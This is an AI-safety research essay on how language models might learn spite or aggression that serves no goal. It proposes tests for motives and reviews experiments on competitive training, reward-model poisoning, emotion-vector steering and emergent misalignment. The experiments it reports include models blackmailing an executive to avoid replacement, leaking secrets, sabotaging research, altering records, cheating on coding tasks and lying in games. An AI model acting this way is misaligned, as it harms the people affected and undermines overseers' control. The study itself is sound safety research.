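Lemieux and Abouzeid's treatment of evidence is worth copying. They treat the reasoning that many AI models write out before acting as an *account*, the kind of explanation a person gives for their conduct, which may or may not be the real reason. They cite a case in which Claude models attacked real systems while writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as a sign that the test set-up was mostly to blame, and later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. Lemieux and Abouzeid also rate their confidence about who acted separately from their confidence about why. Across the 16 rows of their evidence table, confidence that an AI committed the act is mostly high,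 but confidence about the reason is high in only one row, a set of controlled experiments on pricing.

### A classification that assumes no feelings

For machines, then, we need classes based on what a system does under different conditions. We can't use anger or anything else that an observer would have to take on trust. Four classes seem to cover the harms that aren't a means to something else, though we define one of them only so that we can exclude it.

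*Harm valued for itself.* Here, an AI values harm if it picks actions that cause it, finds another way when one is blocked, and gives up other things to get it. As with any other goal, the AI doesn't have to enjoy it. Spite belongs in this class even if it appears only under some conditions, such as toward an opponent.

*Harm enacted as part of a copied role.* A language model that plays a jealous lover may threaten the user without any motive of its own. Harm of this kind should appear and disappear along with the character's other traits, such as its tone of voice and grievances. A copied role can also make harm look instrumental when it isn't. If a chatbot playing a gangster demands $10,000 from a user, a gangster could use the money, but the chatbot has no bank account and nothing to buy.

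*Some harmful acts are habits that were once rewarded.* The shield-collecting AI had a harmless version of such a habit. A model that earned points in training for sabotaging a rival might go on sabotaging others when there are no points to win. We would expect it to repeat the sabotage in situations that resemble its training. Unlike an AI that values harm, we wouldn't expect it to look for a new way to hurt someone when the old one stops working.

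An AI commits a *plain error* if, for example, it confuses two address lists and sends the details of the manager's affair to the whole company. The AI gains nothing, but such cases don't count as harm without a payoff because it didn't foresee the harm. They match Felson's crimes without intended harm and Google DeepMind's category of mistakes. If someone points out the harm and the AI can still stop, it should stop.

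The boundaries between motives are not sharp. If a model plays a cruel character in every conversation and nobody can get it to drop the role, for practical purposes it values harm. A habit could also start out as part of a role. I don't think this overlap is a serious problem, as long as whoever codes an act records the evidence as well as the label.

### Four questions to ask about each act

The first question is **what the act gained**. Let $A$ stand for how well the AI does on all its aims other than the harm itself. The expected gain is

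$$G = E[A \mid \text{harm}] - E[A \mid \text{no harm}].$$

If $G$ is above zero, the harm had an expected payoff. The expectation should use what the AI could have known at the time, because an act can be committed for gain and still fail, as some robberies do. According to OpenAI, most of the agents in the Hugging Face case already had the right answer to their task but believed that the grader also required a particular method, which it didn't check for. Their attack may have gained them nothing, but it would be wrong to code it as pointless, because they were trying to gain something.

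We should also ask **whether the act set back the AI's own aim**, meaning that $G$ is below zero. This is stronger evidence than a $G$ of zero, because an indifferent AI has no reason to sacrifice its aim to cause harm. It doesn't tell us which class the act belongs to, since a habit can also set back the AI's aim, as the shield collecting did.

Another sign is **whether the harm continued after the AI had achieved its aim or could no longer achieve it**. An AI that blackmails someone only to stay switched on has no use for the secret once its shutdown is irreversible. But carrying out a failed threat can make the next one more believable, so the coder needs to know whether the AI could expect to deal with the same people again. Carl Shulman's imagined agent, which made itself value retribution, is a harder case. If it retaliates with nothing left to protect, I would code that act as harm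 valued for itself.

The last question is **whether the act would have happened without the gain**. Researchers can often test this by running a model through the same situation many times with the payoff removed, which nobody can do with a murder committed for insurance money. The test also lets us study mixed motives without having to pick one. Suppose a model leaks the secret in 40 runs out of 100 when the leak would help it and in 10 out of 100 when it wouldn't. The payoff then explains much of the leaking but not all of it.

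The answers we would expect for each class look roughly like this:

| | Expected gain | Cost to its own aim | After the aim is met or lost | Without the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | Yes | No | Stops | Doesn't happen |
| Harm valued for itself | None needed | Accepts some cost | Continues, by any route open to it | Still happens |
| Copied role | Perhaps for the character only | Possible | Continues while the role lasts | Still happens in the role |
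| Habit | None now | Possible | Continues when the old cues appear | Still happens |
| Plain error | None from the harm | Possible | Stops once the AI learns of the harm | Can still happen |

A coder who records "gained nothing" may only have failed to find the gain, because an agent in a complicated environment could have a use for something that looks worthless to us. I think a blank answer to the question about gain should therefore never settle the matter alone. The right code is "unknown" if there is no sign that the act left the agent worse off or that the agent continued after its aim was gone, and no one has rerun the case without the payoff.

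In one variant of the blackmail case, the AI threatens to expose the manager's affair, the manager cancels the shutdown, and the AI publishes the secret anyway. The AI already had what it wanted, so the leak gained it nothing obvious and probably hurt its aim by giving the manager a strong reason to reinstate the shutdown. That is decent evidence against harm as a means. But the coder should first check whether the AI had read the manager's reply, because if it hadn't, it may have thought the threat still stood. If it had, the other motive classes remain possible, and the coder can separate them by changing the situation. One test is to give the model a different character and see whether the leak disappears. Another is to block its access to email and see whether it looks for another way to publish.

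## How competition and reward errors could teach an AI spite or cruelty

Developers don't set out to build an AI that values harm for its own sake, so a threat model that includes one has to explain how training could produce it by accident. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give one detailed explanation in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI might cause suffering on a vast scale. They call an agent spiteful if, "at least under some conditions", it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what other agents want.

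### Spite, vengeance and sadism

A generally spiteful agent wants to frustrate anyone it deals with. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm, and an agent with group-directed spite targets only members of a particular group. Macé and colleagues note that general spite is rare in people. The wish to punish wrongdoers is very common, though, and hatred of outsiders seems to have played a large part in genocides.

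We can write spite as a formula:

$$u = \text{own gain} - \alpha \times \text{other's gain}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Here $u$ is how much the agent likes an outcome, and $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to the other's loss. If $\alpha$ were zero, the agent would be indifferent to others, like Bostrom's calculator of pi. For a vengeful agent, $\alpha$ is above zero only toward those who seem to have done wrong. If an act costs the agent $c$ and costs the victim $h$, the agent does it when

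$$\alpha h > c.$$

An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ will therefore give up one point to cost someone else three, but not to cost them one.

Spite is close to *sadism*, an intrinsic preference for others' suffering. Suppose an AI secretly deletes a manager's application for a job at another company, and she never finds out and stays happily in her current job. This would satisfy a spiteful AI, because she wanted the other job, but not a sadistic one, because she didn't suffer. Most cruel acts would satisfy both motives, since people badly want not to suffer. But contests are more likely to teach spite than sadism, because the score depends on whether the opponent loses, not on how the opponent feels.

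Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. A model could imitate spiteful people, learn spite because it makes threats believable, learn it as a proxy for winning, or generalize badly from a harmless lesson to new situations.

### Making threats believable

Carl Shulman imagined an agent that gave itself a desire for retribution so that its rivals would believe its threats. Training could produce the same desire without anyone choosing it.

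Suppose two AIs have ten points to share. The first proposes a split, and if the second rejects it, both get nothing. An AI that cares only about its own points will accept a single point, so a proposer who knows this offers one. A spiteful AI with $\alpha = 0.5$ values an offer of $x$ points at

$$x - 0.5\,(10 - x).$$

The spiteful AI values an offer of three at −0.5, an offer of four at +1, and a rejection at zero, so it will reject three and accept four. A proposer who knows this offers four, and the spiteful AI earns four times as much as the selfish one without ever having to reject an offer. Training that reinforces high scores would reinforce its spite too.

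Training keeps the spite because it earns points, but the AI rejects a low offer because it wants the proposer to lose out, even in a final game with a stranger.

Spite helps the AI in this way only if the proposer knows about it. A proposer that can't tell the two AIs apart may offer one point to both, and the spiteful AI will reject the offer and get nothing. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that in economists' models of how such preferences evolve, selection doesn't favour spite that nobody can observe. Language models can't read each other's motives directly, but an AI that trains against copies of itself would learn from experience which offers they reject.

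### Winning by making others lose

Competition could also teach spite without any threats. Suppose an AI and a rival both build things for points, and the AI can spend its turn building or sabotaging the rival's work:

| Move | AI's score | Rival's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 2 | 3 | Rival |
| Sabotage | 1 | 0 | AI |

If the trainers reward points, the AI learns to build, which earns it two points, rather than sabotage, which earns it one. If they reward whoever wins, it learns to sabotage, even though it earns one point fewer. By the formula, building is worth $2 - 3\alpha$ and sabotage is worth 1, so an agent that valued outcomes in points would choose sabotage only if $\alpha$ were above one third. Rewarding the winner therefore trains the AI to act as a fairly spiteful agent would.

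An AI that sabotages other builders to win a contest isn't necessarily spiteful. It may have learned to do whatever wins, in which case it will leave others alone once there is nothing to win. But it may have learned a cruder rule, such as keeping other builders' scores down. Both rules earn the same reward in every contest, so the rewards don't favor either one. If a company later puts an AI with the cruder rule to work beside another team's AI, it will sabotage that AI even though the contest is over.

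Macé and colleagues are unsure how long such a motive would last. If motives that form early in training tend to become a model's final goals, some early contests could have a permanent effect. If the outcome depends only on what training rewards overall, a few contests would matter little, but frequent contests could still produce spite.

Games like chess are a weaker teacher of spite than one might expect. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so the formula becomes

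$$u = (1 + \alpha) \times \text{own gain}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ multiplies every outcome by the same amount, so it never changes which move is best. Training on zero-sum games can't distinguish a spiteful player from one that just wants to win, so it neither rewards spite nor corrects it. Macé and colleagues suggest that many such games could push an AI toward general spite, because lowering the opponent's reward is such a good stand-in for doing well. The algebra shows only that spite would fit the training as well as other motives. In the building contest, by contrast, an AI that cares only about its own points keeps losing.

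### Punishments that training never tests

An AI can also learn a sensible strategy that becomes vicious in a new situation. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. When the same players meet many times, one strategy, called *grim trigger*, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever.

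Two AIs that both use grim trigger cooperate in every round and earn 3 points each time. They would earn the same if the punishment for defecting lasted only one round, or if it consisted of wiping the partner's hard drive. Training adjusts a model according to the rewards for what it actually did, and these two never punished anyone, so training doesn't reduce an excessive punishment to a reasonable size. If a network fault lost a partner's message after training, the AI could mistake this for a defection and retaliate without limit.

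Macé and colleagues add that a plain wish to hurt defectors may be easier for a model to learn than a calculation of how much punishment deters them. Something similar may have happened in people. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of revenge research by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people often give deterrence as their reason for revenge. But when people decide how severely to punish, they pay more attention to how bad the offence was than to what would prevent the next one. In economic games, they also punish partners they know they won't meet again.

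AI agents can learn to punish in proportion. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a training method that teaches models to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones. In one of its examples, an agent turned greedy after its partner did, then cooperated again once its partner did. These agents trained partly against older versions of themselves, which probably meant that punishments occurred during training and could be corrected there.

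### Rewards that point the wrong way

A faulty reward can teach bad behaviour with no rival present. An old but instructive case comes from Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who were training a language model to continue pieces of text in a positive tone. Training was supposed to maximise

$$r - \beta K,$$

where $r$ is a score learned from human ratings, $K$ measures how far the model's language has drifted from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still had to write natural language. In effect, training maximised

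$$-r - \beta K,$$

and the model looked for the worst-rated text that was still fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

A reward that measures how much people like something also measures how much they hate it, so one flipped sign can train a model to behave badly. This model wasn't acting out of spite or trying to offend anyone. But if developers rewarded an AI for other people's gains, the same mistake would reward it for their losses, which is the formula for spite. A fault that spoils every output is at least easy to spot soon afterwards, though.

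A subtler fault can start in one subject and spread to others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately corrupted *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. They fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the harmful answer was labelled as the better one. Before this, one reward model never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs on advice. Afterwards, it did so 86% of the time in seven subjects other than medicine, including law, personal finance and home safety. A comparison copy, fine-tuned to prefer politer medical answers, chose harmful advice less than 10% of the time.

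The corrupted model's overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about 5 points, from 84 to 79, so a developer who looked only at that number could easily have missed the problem. Its score on the safety part of the benchmark fell by 11 points. A language model trained on the scores the corrupted model gives would get more reward for worse advice.

A reward can also work as intended and still encourage harm. Text adventures, which are games played by typing commands, sometimes award points for killing or stealing. If killing a guard earns five points and walking past him earns none, an agent trained on the score will learn to kill guards. The agent does this harm to earn points, but the worry is that it will also harm others where doing so earns none.

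Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans tested a much milder version of this in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They rewarded a language model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner, and it learned to defect. It then became more selfish in other tasks, such as deciding how much to share with another player. This selfishness was indifference to others, with $\alpha$ close to zero, rather than spite.

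### Greed or spite?

Other recent experiments on competitive training have also mostly produced greed. Piche and colleagues trained several families of language models in three two-player games, rewarding each model for its own points. With ordinary training methods, all of them became greedy. In one game, the players divided hats, books and balls, and the models learned to claim as many of each as they could, including items worth 1 to them and 10 to their partner. In another, a model playing against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B sometimes learned to lie about the rules to take more coins, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock.

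In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Here too the harm was instrumental, because it helped the models gain sales or attention.

None of this rules out spite, because greedy and spiteful players behave the same way in many games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth $3 - 3\alpha$. Against a defector, defecting is worth $1 - \alpha$ and cooperating is worth $-5\alpha$. Defecting is better whether $\alpha$ is zero or much larger, so both players defect. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations with simpler agents, in which a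 negative weight on the partner's payoff produced no distinct spiteful behaviour. To detect spite, researchers need a game in which harming the other player lowers a player's own payoff.

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight language models a game of this sort, with points for the model and for a peer. One version had the options below. The last column, calculated from the formula for spite, shows which values of $\alpha$ would make each option best.

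| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Best if $\alpha$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved toward options that badly hurt the peer, even when doing so also hurt Llama. After the peer made an aggressive move, Qwen 3 30B gave up four points to reduce the peer's score. Mistral Small stayed cooperative throughout.

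Of these results, this one comes closest to spite, but there are other explanations. The researchers told the models whether they were ahead or behind, so some may have treated the game as a contest they were supposed to win. The choice alone is also weak evidence of motive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 may simply have been repeating an answer, since they kept choosing B across different versions of the game and defended it on ethical grounds, even though in the version above B leaves the model one point worse off and the peer six.

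The study also tested finished models with prompts, so it doesn't show whether competition during training taught them anything. The same limitation applies to *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), in which models under extreme competitive pressure exaggerated their own contributions, criticised their peers and adopted an incendiary tone. Without that pressure, most models seem far from spiteful. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested prefer to split money equally and dislike inequality more than people in experiments typically do. But changes to the prompt easily shifted these preferences.

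A more direct test would be to train a model to be spiteful and see how far the spite spreads. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes experiments of this kind at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where researchers fine-tune a model to act spitefully in simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma and then observe it in other settings. These experiments could show whether spite generalises, but not whether ordinary competition would produce it. The Center's later *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses more on how malicious traits emerge, including sadism unrelated to conflict.

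### How much do language models compete in training?

The main doubt about the competitive routes is that language models have rarely trained against rivals. When Macé and colleagues wrote in 2023, a typical chatbot learned to predict text and then to give answers that people rated highly, so it had no opponent to sabotage. The researchers acknowledged that the importance of their work depended partly on whether developers would train AIs in settings that favour spite.

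Some common training methods use relative scores. In one, a model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average. But the attempts can't interfere with each other, so an answer can beat the average only by being better. Sabotage can raise a model's reward only if its score is relative and the model can also affect its rival.

As recently as 2025, Piche and colleagues wrote that developers train agents from a "single-agent" perspective, which treats other agents as part of a fixed environment. Researchers have begun to move away from this. *GameSmith* (October 2026) uses synthesised games to scale up zero-sum self-play, in which a model trains by competing against itself. By the algebra above, such training wouldn't favour spite, but it wouldn't remove any a model already had. The doubt is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, though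 a research project is poor evidence of how the large AI companies train the models they sell.

More competition does not necessarily produce more spite. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which two models argue in front of a judge. In one experiment, the researchers instructed one debater to give wrong answers. It complied at first, making inexplicable leaps of logic, but later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. A debater can win by being right, whereas the AI in the building contest could win only by wrecking its rival's work. A threat model for competitive training should therefore list the ways a model can win and note whether any of them involve hurting its opponent.

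## How an AI could copy aggression from human writing

A language model could also learn aggression with no rival to beat and no fault in its rewards, by imitating people. The argument has four steps:

1. Human writing records a great many insults, cruelties and acts of revenge, in novels, news reports and online arguments.
2. A model that has to predict such text in pretraining does better if it represents the fact that a person is angry.
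3. Post-training gives the model a character to play but leaves this knowledge in place. Developers can't specify how the character should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people.
4. Some situations would make a person in the character's position angry. The model may then have its character do what an angry person would do, which is sometimes to hurt someone for no gain.

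Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, make much the same argument about emotions in general. They compare the model to a novelist writing the assistant as a character, and point out that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one.

Nobody disputes the first step, and the second is plausible. The fourth is much less certain, because knowing how angry people behave is different from behaving that way. An assistant needs this knowledge for its ordinary work, such as noticing that a customer is furious and calming him down.

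### Angry people and fictional machines

A model could copy aggression from writing about angry people or from stories about evil AIs, but writing about angry people is the more likely source of harm that serves no goal. Angry people often act against their own interests, as when someone smashes an ex-partner's car windows and ends up in court. AI villains usually have a goal, such as staying switched on or taking control, and they kill people who get in the way. A model that copied these villains would mostly do harm that looks like a means to an end.

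As a remedy, a developer can remove most writing about AI from the training data and lose less than a tenth of the data. Removing anger would be far harder because it appears in so much of what people write, and the model would then struggle to understand a complaint.

### Finding anger inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. For each emotion $e$, they then calculated

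$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a},$$

where $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all the emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity that distinguishes stories about anger, say, from stories about other feelings. The researchers ignored the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

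The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector grew more active as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, although only the number in the message changed. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, describes the "angry" vector becoming active when a user asks for help keeping a product's young, low-income users with "high-spending behavior" engaged. This vector can therefore become active in a fairly ordinary conversation, though here it accompanied the model's recognition that the request was harmful.

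To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which adds a pattern to a model's activity while it works:

$$a' = a + s\,n\,\hat{v}_e.$$

Here $a$ is the normal activation, $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length one, $n$ is the typical size of the model's activations, and $s$ sets the strength of the steering. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Steering with the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average. On the usual chess scale, a drop of that size would reduce an activity's win rate against an equally rated one from 50% to about 15%. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised ratings by 212 points.

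Anthropic reports that the model's emotion vectors come from pretraining, and that post-training changes how active they are. This supports the third step of the imitation argument. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the "gloomy" and "broody" vectors more active and the "exasperated" vector less active, which is mildly reassuring about anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting mood. The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. When the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions for a while and may then return to the assistant's. This is evidence against a grudge that persists by itself, but a model can still pick up anger from earlier parts of a conversation.

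### Blackmail under desperation and anger

The researchers also steered an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 through a blackmail test. The model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced and knew that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering it toward desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, while steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to zero.

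Moderate steering toward anger raised the blackmail rate, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage.

This is very close to expressive aggression. The angry model still faced replacement, and it gave up its bargaining leverage. The act seems to have set back the model's own aim, which is evidence that the harm was not a means to that aim. Desperation, by contrast, made an instrumental harm more frequent without changing its purpose.

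But exposing the affair might have had a purpose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) includes the reasoning of another Claude model in a similar scenario. That model considered telling the company's leaders about the affair because this "might undermine his credibility and cause delays", but rejected the idea as unethical. A steered model could have had the same idea and acted on it. Strong steering can also make a model generally less competent, so a steered model might be attempting blackmail and doing it badly. Steering the model equally strongly along an unrelated vector would help to rule that out.

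Even if the leak was pure aggression, the researchers induced the anger by making a pattern in one model very strong, and we don't know whether any real situation would make it that strong. The experiment does show that the model already had the capacity to leak secrets out of anger, since the researchers didn't teach it to do so and only strengthened a pattern it already had.

Anthropic also notes that the released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in this test. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that wasn't trained on such scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have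 never blackmailed anyone in the test. Those models were tested without steering, so the results don't show how strong anger would affect a newer model.

Calm writing is not good evidence that such a pattern is inactive. In a separate test with programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, steering it toward desperation made it cheat more, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Its reasoning could presumably stay just as calm during a vindictive act.

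### Results from open models

Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. They have mostly confirmed that the vectors exist but have learned much less about what the vectors do.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 2 27B after pretraining but before any training as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude write a new set of 205,200 stories and extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions. As in Claude, the largest difference among the vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The emotions' positions on that scale correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. This is good evidence that a model can get its emotion concepts from pretraining alone.

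The result is less impressive because much of the same structure was already present in the fixed list of numbers that Gemma stores for each word, before any processing. A model could have learned that "furious" is like "enraged" without learning what furious people do.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without assistant training. All six models had the same basic arrangement of emotions, and assistant training changed it little. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar scale from unpleasant to pleasant in two smaller models. The scale from calm to intense emotions was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. Neither study tried steering.

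*Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, did include steering. One of the main differences among its vectors ran from "serene" and "peaceful" to "vindictive", "spiteful" and "vengeful", so the model represents spite as a concept. In a version of the blackmail test, Gemma blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. With 100 runs per condition, a gap at least as wide as the one between 82% and 91% would occur about 6% of the time if steering had no effect. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. The experiment didn't test steering with anger.

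The evidence from still smaller models is limited and mixed. In a pilot with four prompts, *Under Pressure* (2026) reports that steering toward pressure raised one model's chance of taking a shortcut from 52% to 59% but lowered a smaller model's from 16% to 12%. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), inducing anger made some agents in a gambling game explore their options less and others explore more, with no significant effect on how well they chose. None of these open-model experiments tested whether strong anger makes a model hurt someone at its own expense. The evidence that it does comes, so far, from one snapshot of one company's model.

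### Changing what a model reads about AI

The experiments on fictional villains come from a different worry, that models learn from human writing how AIs are supposed to behave and then act that way. Alex Turner called for tests of this idea in 2025, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. Shah and colleagues suggested filtering "AI doom" text out of training data. They cited an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which a model began reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) after training on documents about it. They also noted that a filtered model might be less useful for safety research.

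Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct test. They compared four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed in what they had read about AI. One version read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with unflattering ones about other intelligent non-humans, which together made up about 9% of the text. The last two read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs either misbehaved or behaved well under pressure. The researchers then described situations to each model as an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good action and a misaligned one. The rates of misaligned choices before any post-training were:

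| Training text | Situations that the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on writing about AI clearly affected these models. Adding examples of good AIs had a large effect that carried over to new situations, but the effect of adding villainous AIs was small and limited to situations like those in training. The filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as the villains, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 45% to 31% to removing villains.

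The models received identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model pretrained with added documents about villains also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But in some variants where the villain documents were added only late in pretraining, the harm survived post-training.

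These results have little bearing on spite, because Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned choices to be attractive as means to an end, such as building a successor loyal to the AI's own values. An experiment on harm that serves no further goal would have to add or remove stories of vindictive people or sadistic machines, then give the model a chance to hurt someone without gaining anything by it.

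In a statement carried by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the original source of its models' blackmail was internet text that portrays AI "as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues had concluded that post-training mostly failed to prevent the blackmail, rather than encouraging it. Almost all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, so a model acting on its own with access to email relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

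The main experiment on this point added training documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that good examples help, but not that AI villains caused the problem, since a model could just as well have learned from human characters that cornered people resort to blackmail.

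AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* predicts that the problem will shrink because post-training takes up a growing share of training compute, which should make future models depend less on characters they read about in pretraining. This is plausible, but it assumes that the share of compute roughly tracks the influence on a model's values, which is the project's intuition. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that began post-training better behaved because of the added documents stayed better behaved through further reinforcement learning. This suggests that what a model reads early in training can have lasting effects, at least when the material is good.

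### Is it only role-play?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the models have any motive to hurt people. The sceptic would say that the model in the blackmail test wrote a scene in which an angry assistant leaks a secret, much as it would for a novel. Sofroniew and colleagues partly allow this reading. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they attribute functional emotions to the model "in its role-playing the Assistant character" and don't claim that it feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

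The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross make the objection more specific. Anger changes what people notice, how quickly they decide and what they are motivated to do, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's vectors alter its output as any other feature of the context would, without reorganising how it processes information or shifting its motivation. The switch from blackmail to exposure looks a bit like a shift in motivation, but it doesn't show that the model could sustain one by itself, because the researchers were maintaining the anger from outside the model.

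The objection that the AI is only playing a role is probably right about many cases, and it matters for classification. If a model reveals a manager's affair only because its character would, the act belongs under harm enacted as part of a copied role. But the manager is harmed just as much, because an agent with access to a company's email can send a real message while playing a role. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes AI agents in simulated deployments that altered records and hid a code change. In a real company, either act would cause the same damage whether or not the agent had a motive.

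We can test how much an AI's role explains its misbehavior by changing only its name. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more under other names than as Claude, as we would expect if it were partly playing whichever character the text suggested. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, the character that Anthropic had trained to be safe.

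## How training on a narrow fault can produce broad malice

A developer can also accidentally make an assistant malicious by training it on data that never mentions hurting anyone. *Emergent misalignment* is broad malicious behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad output. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, found it while studying something else. They released their results in February 2025, and Nature published them in January 2026.

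### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's group wanted to know how well language models can describe their own tendencies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, they fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asked for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o to rate itself, it gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment.

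The low alignment score led the researchers to test the model further. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but when they moved on to harmless questions, it said that AIs should enslave humans and praised the Nazis. It also suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

How often this happened depended on the questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions, but only 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attribute the gap to how Betley's group chose the questions. The group fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards for their interesting results. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how the model behaves in general.

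The rate also varied by model. Before the training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. After the same training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them much more often, at a rate of 48% in a follow-up study, according to the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper.

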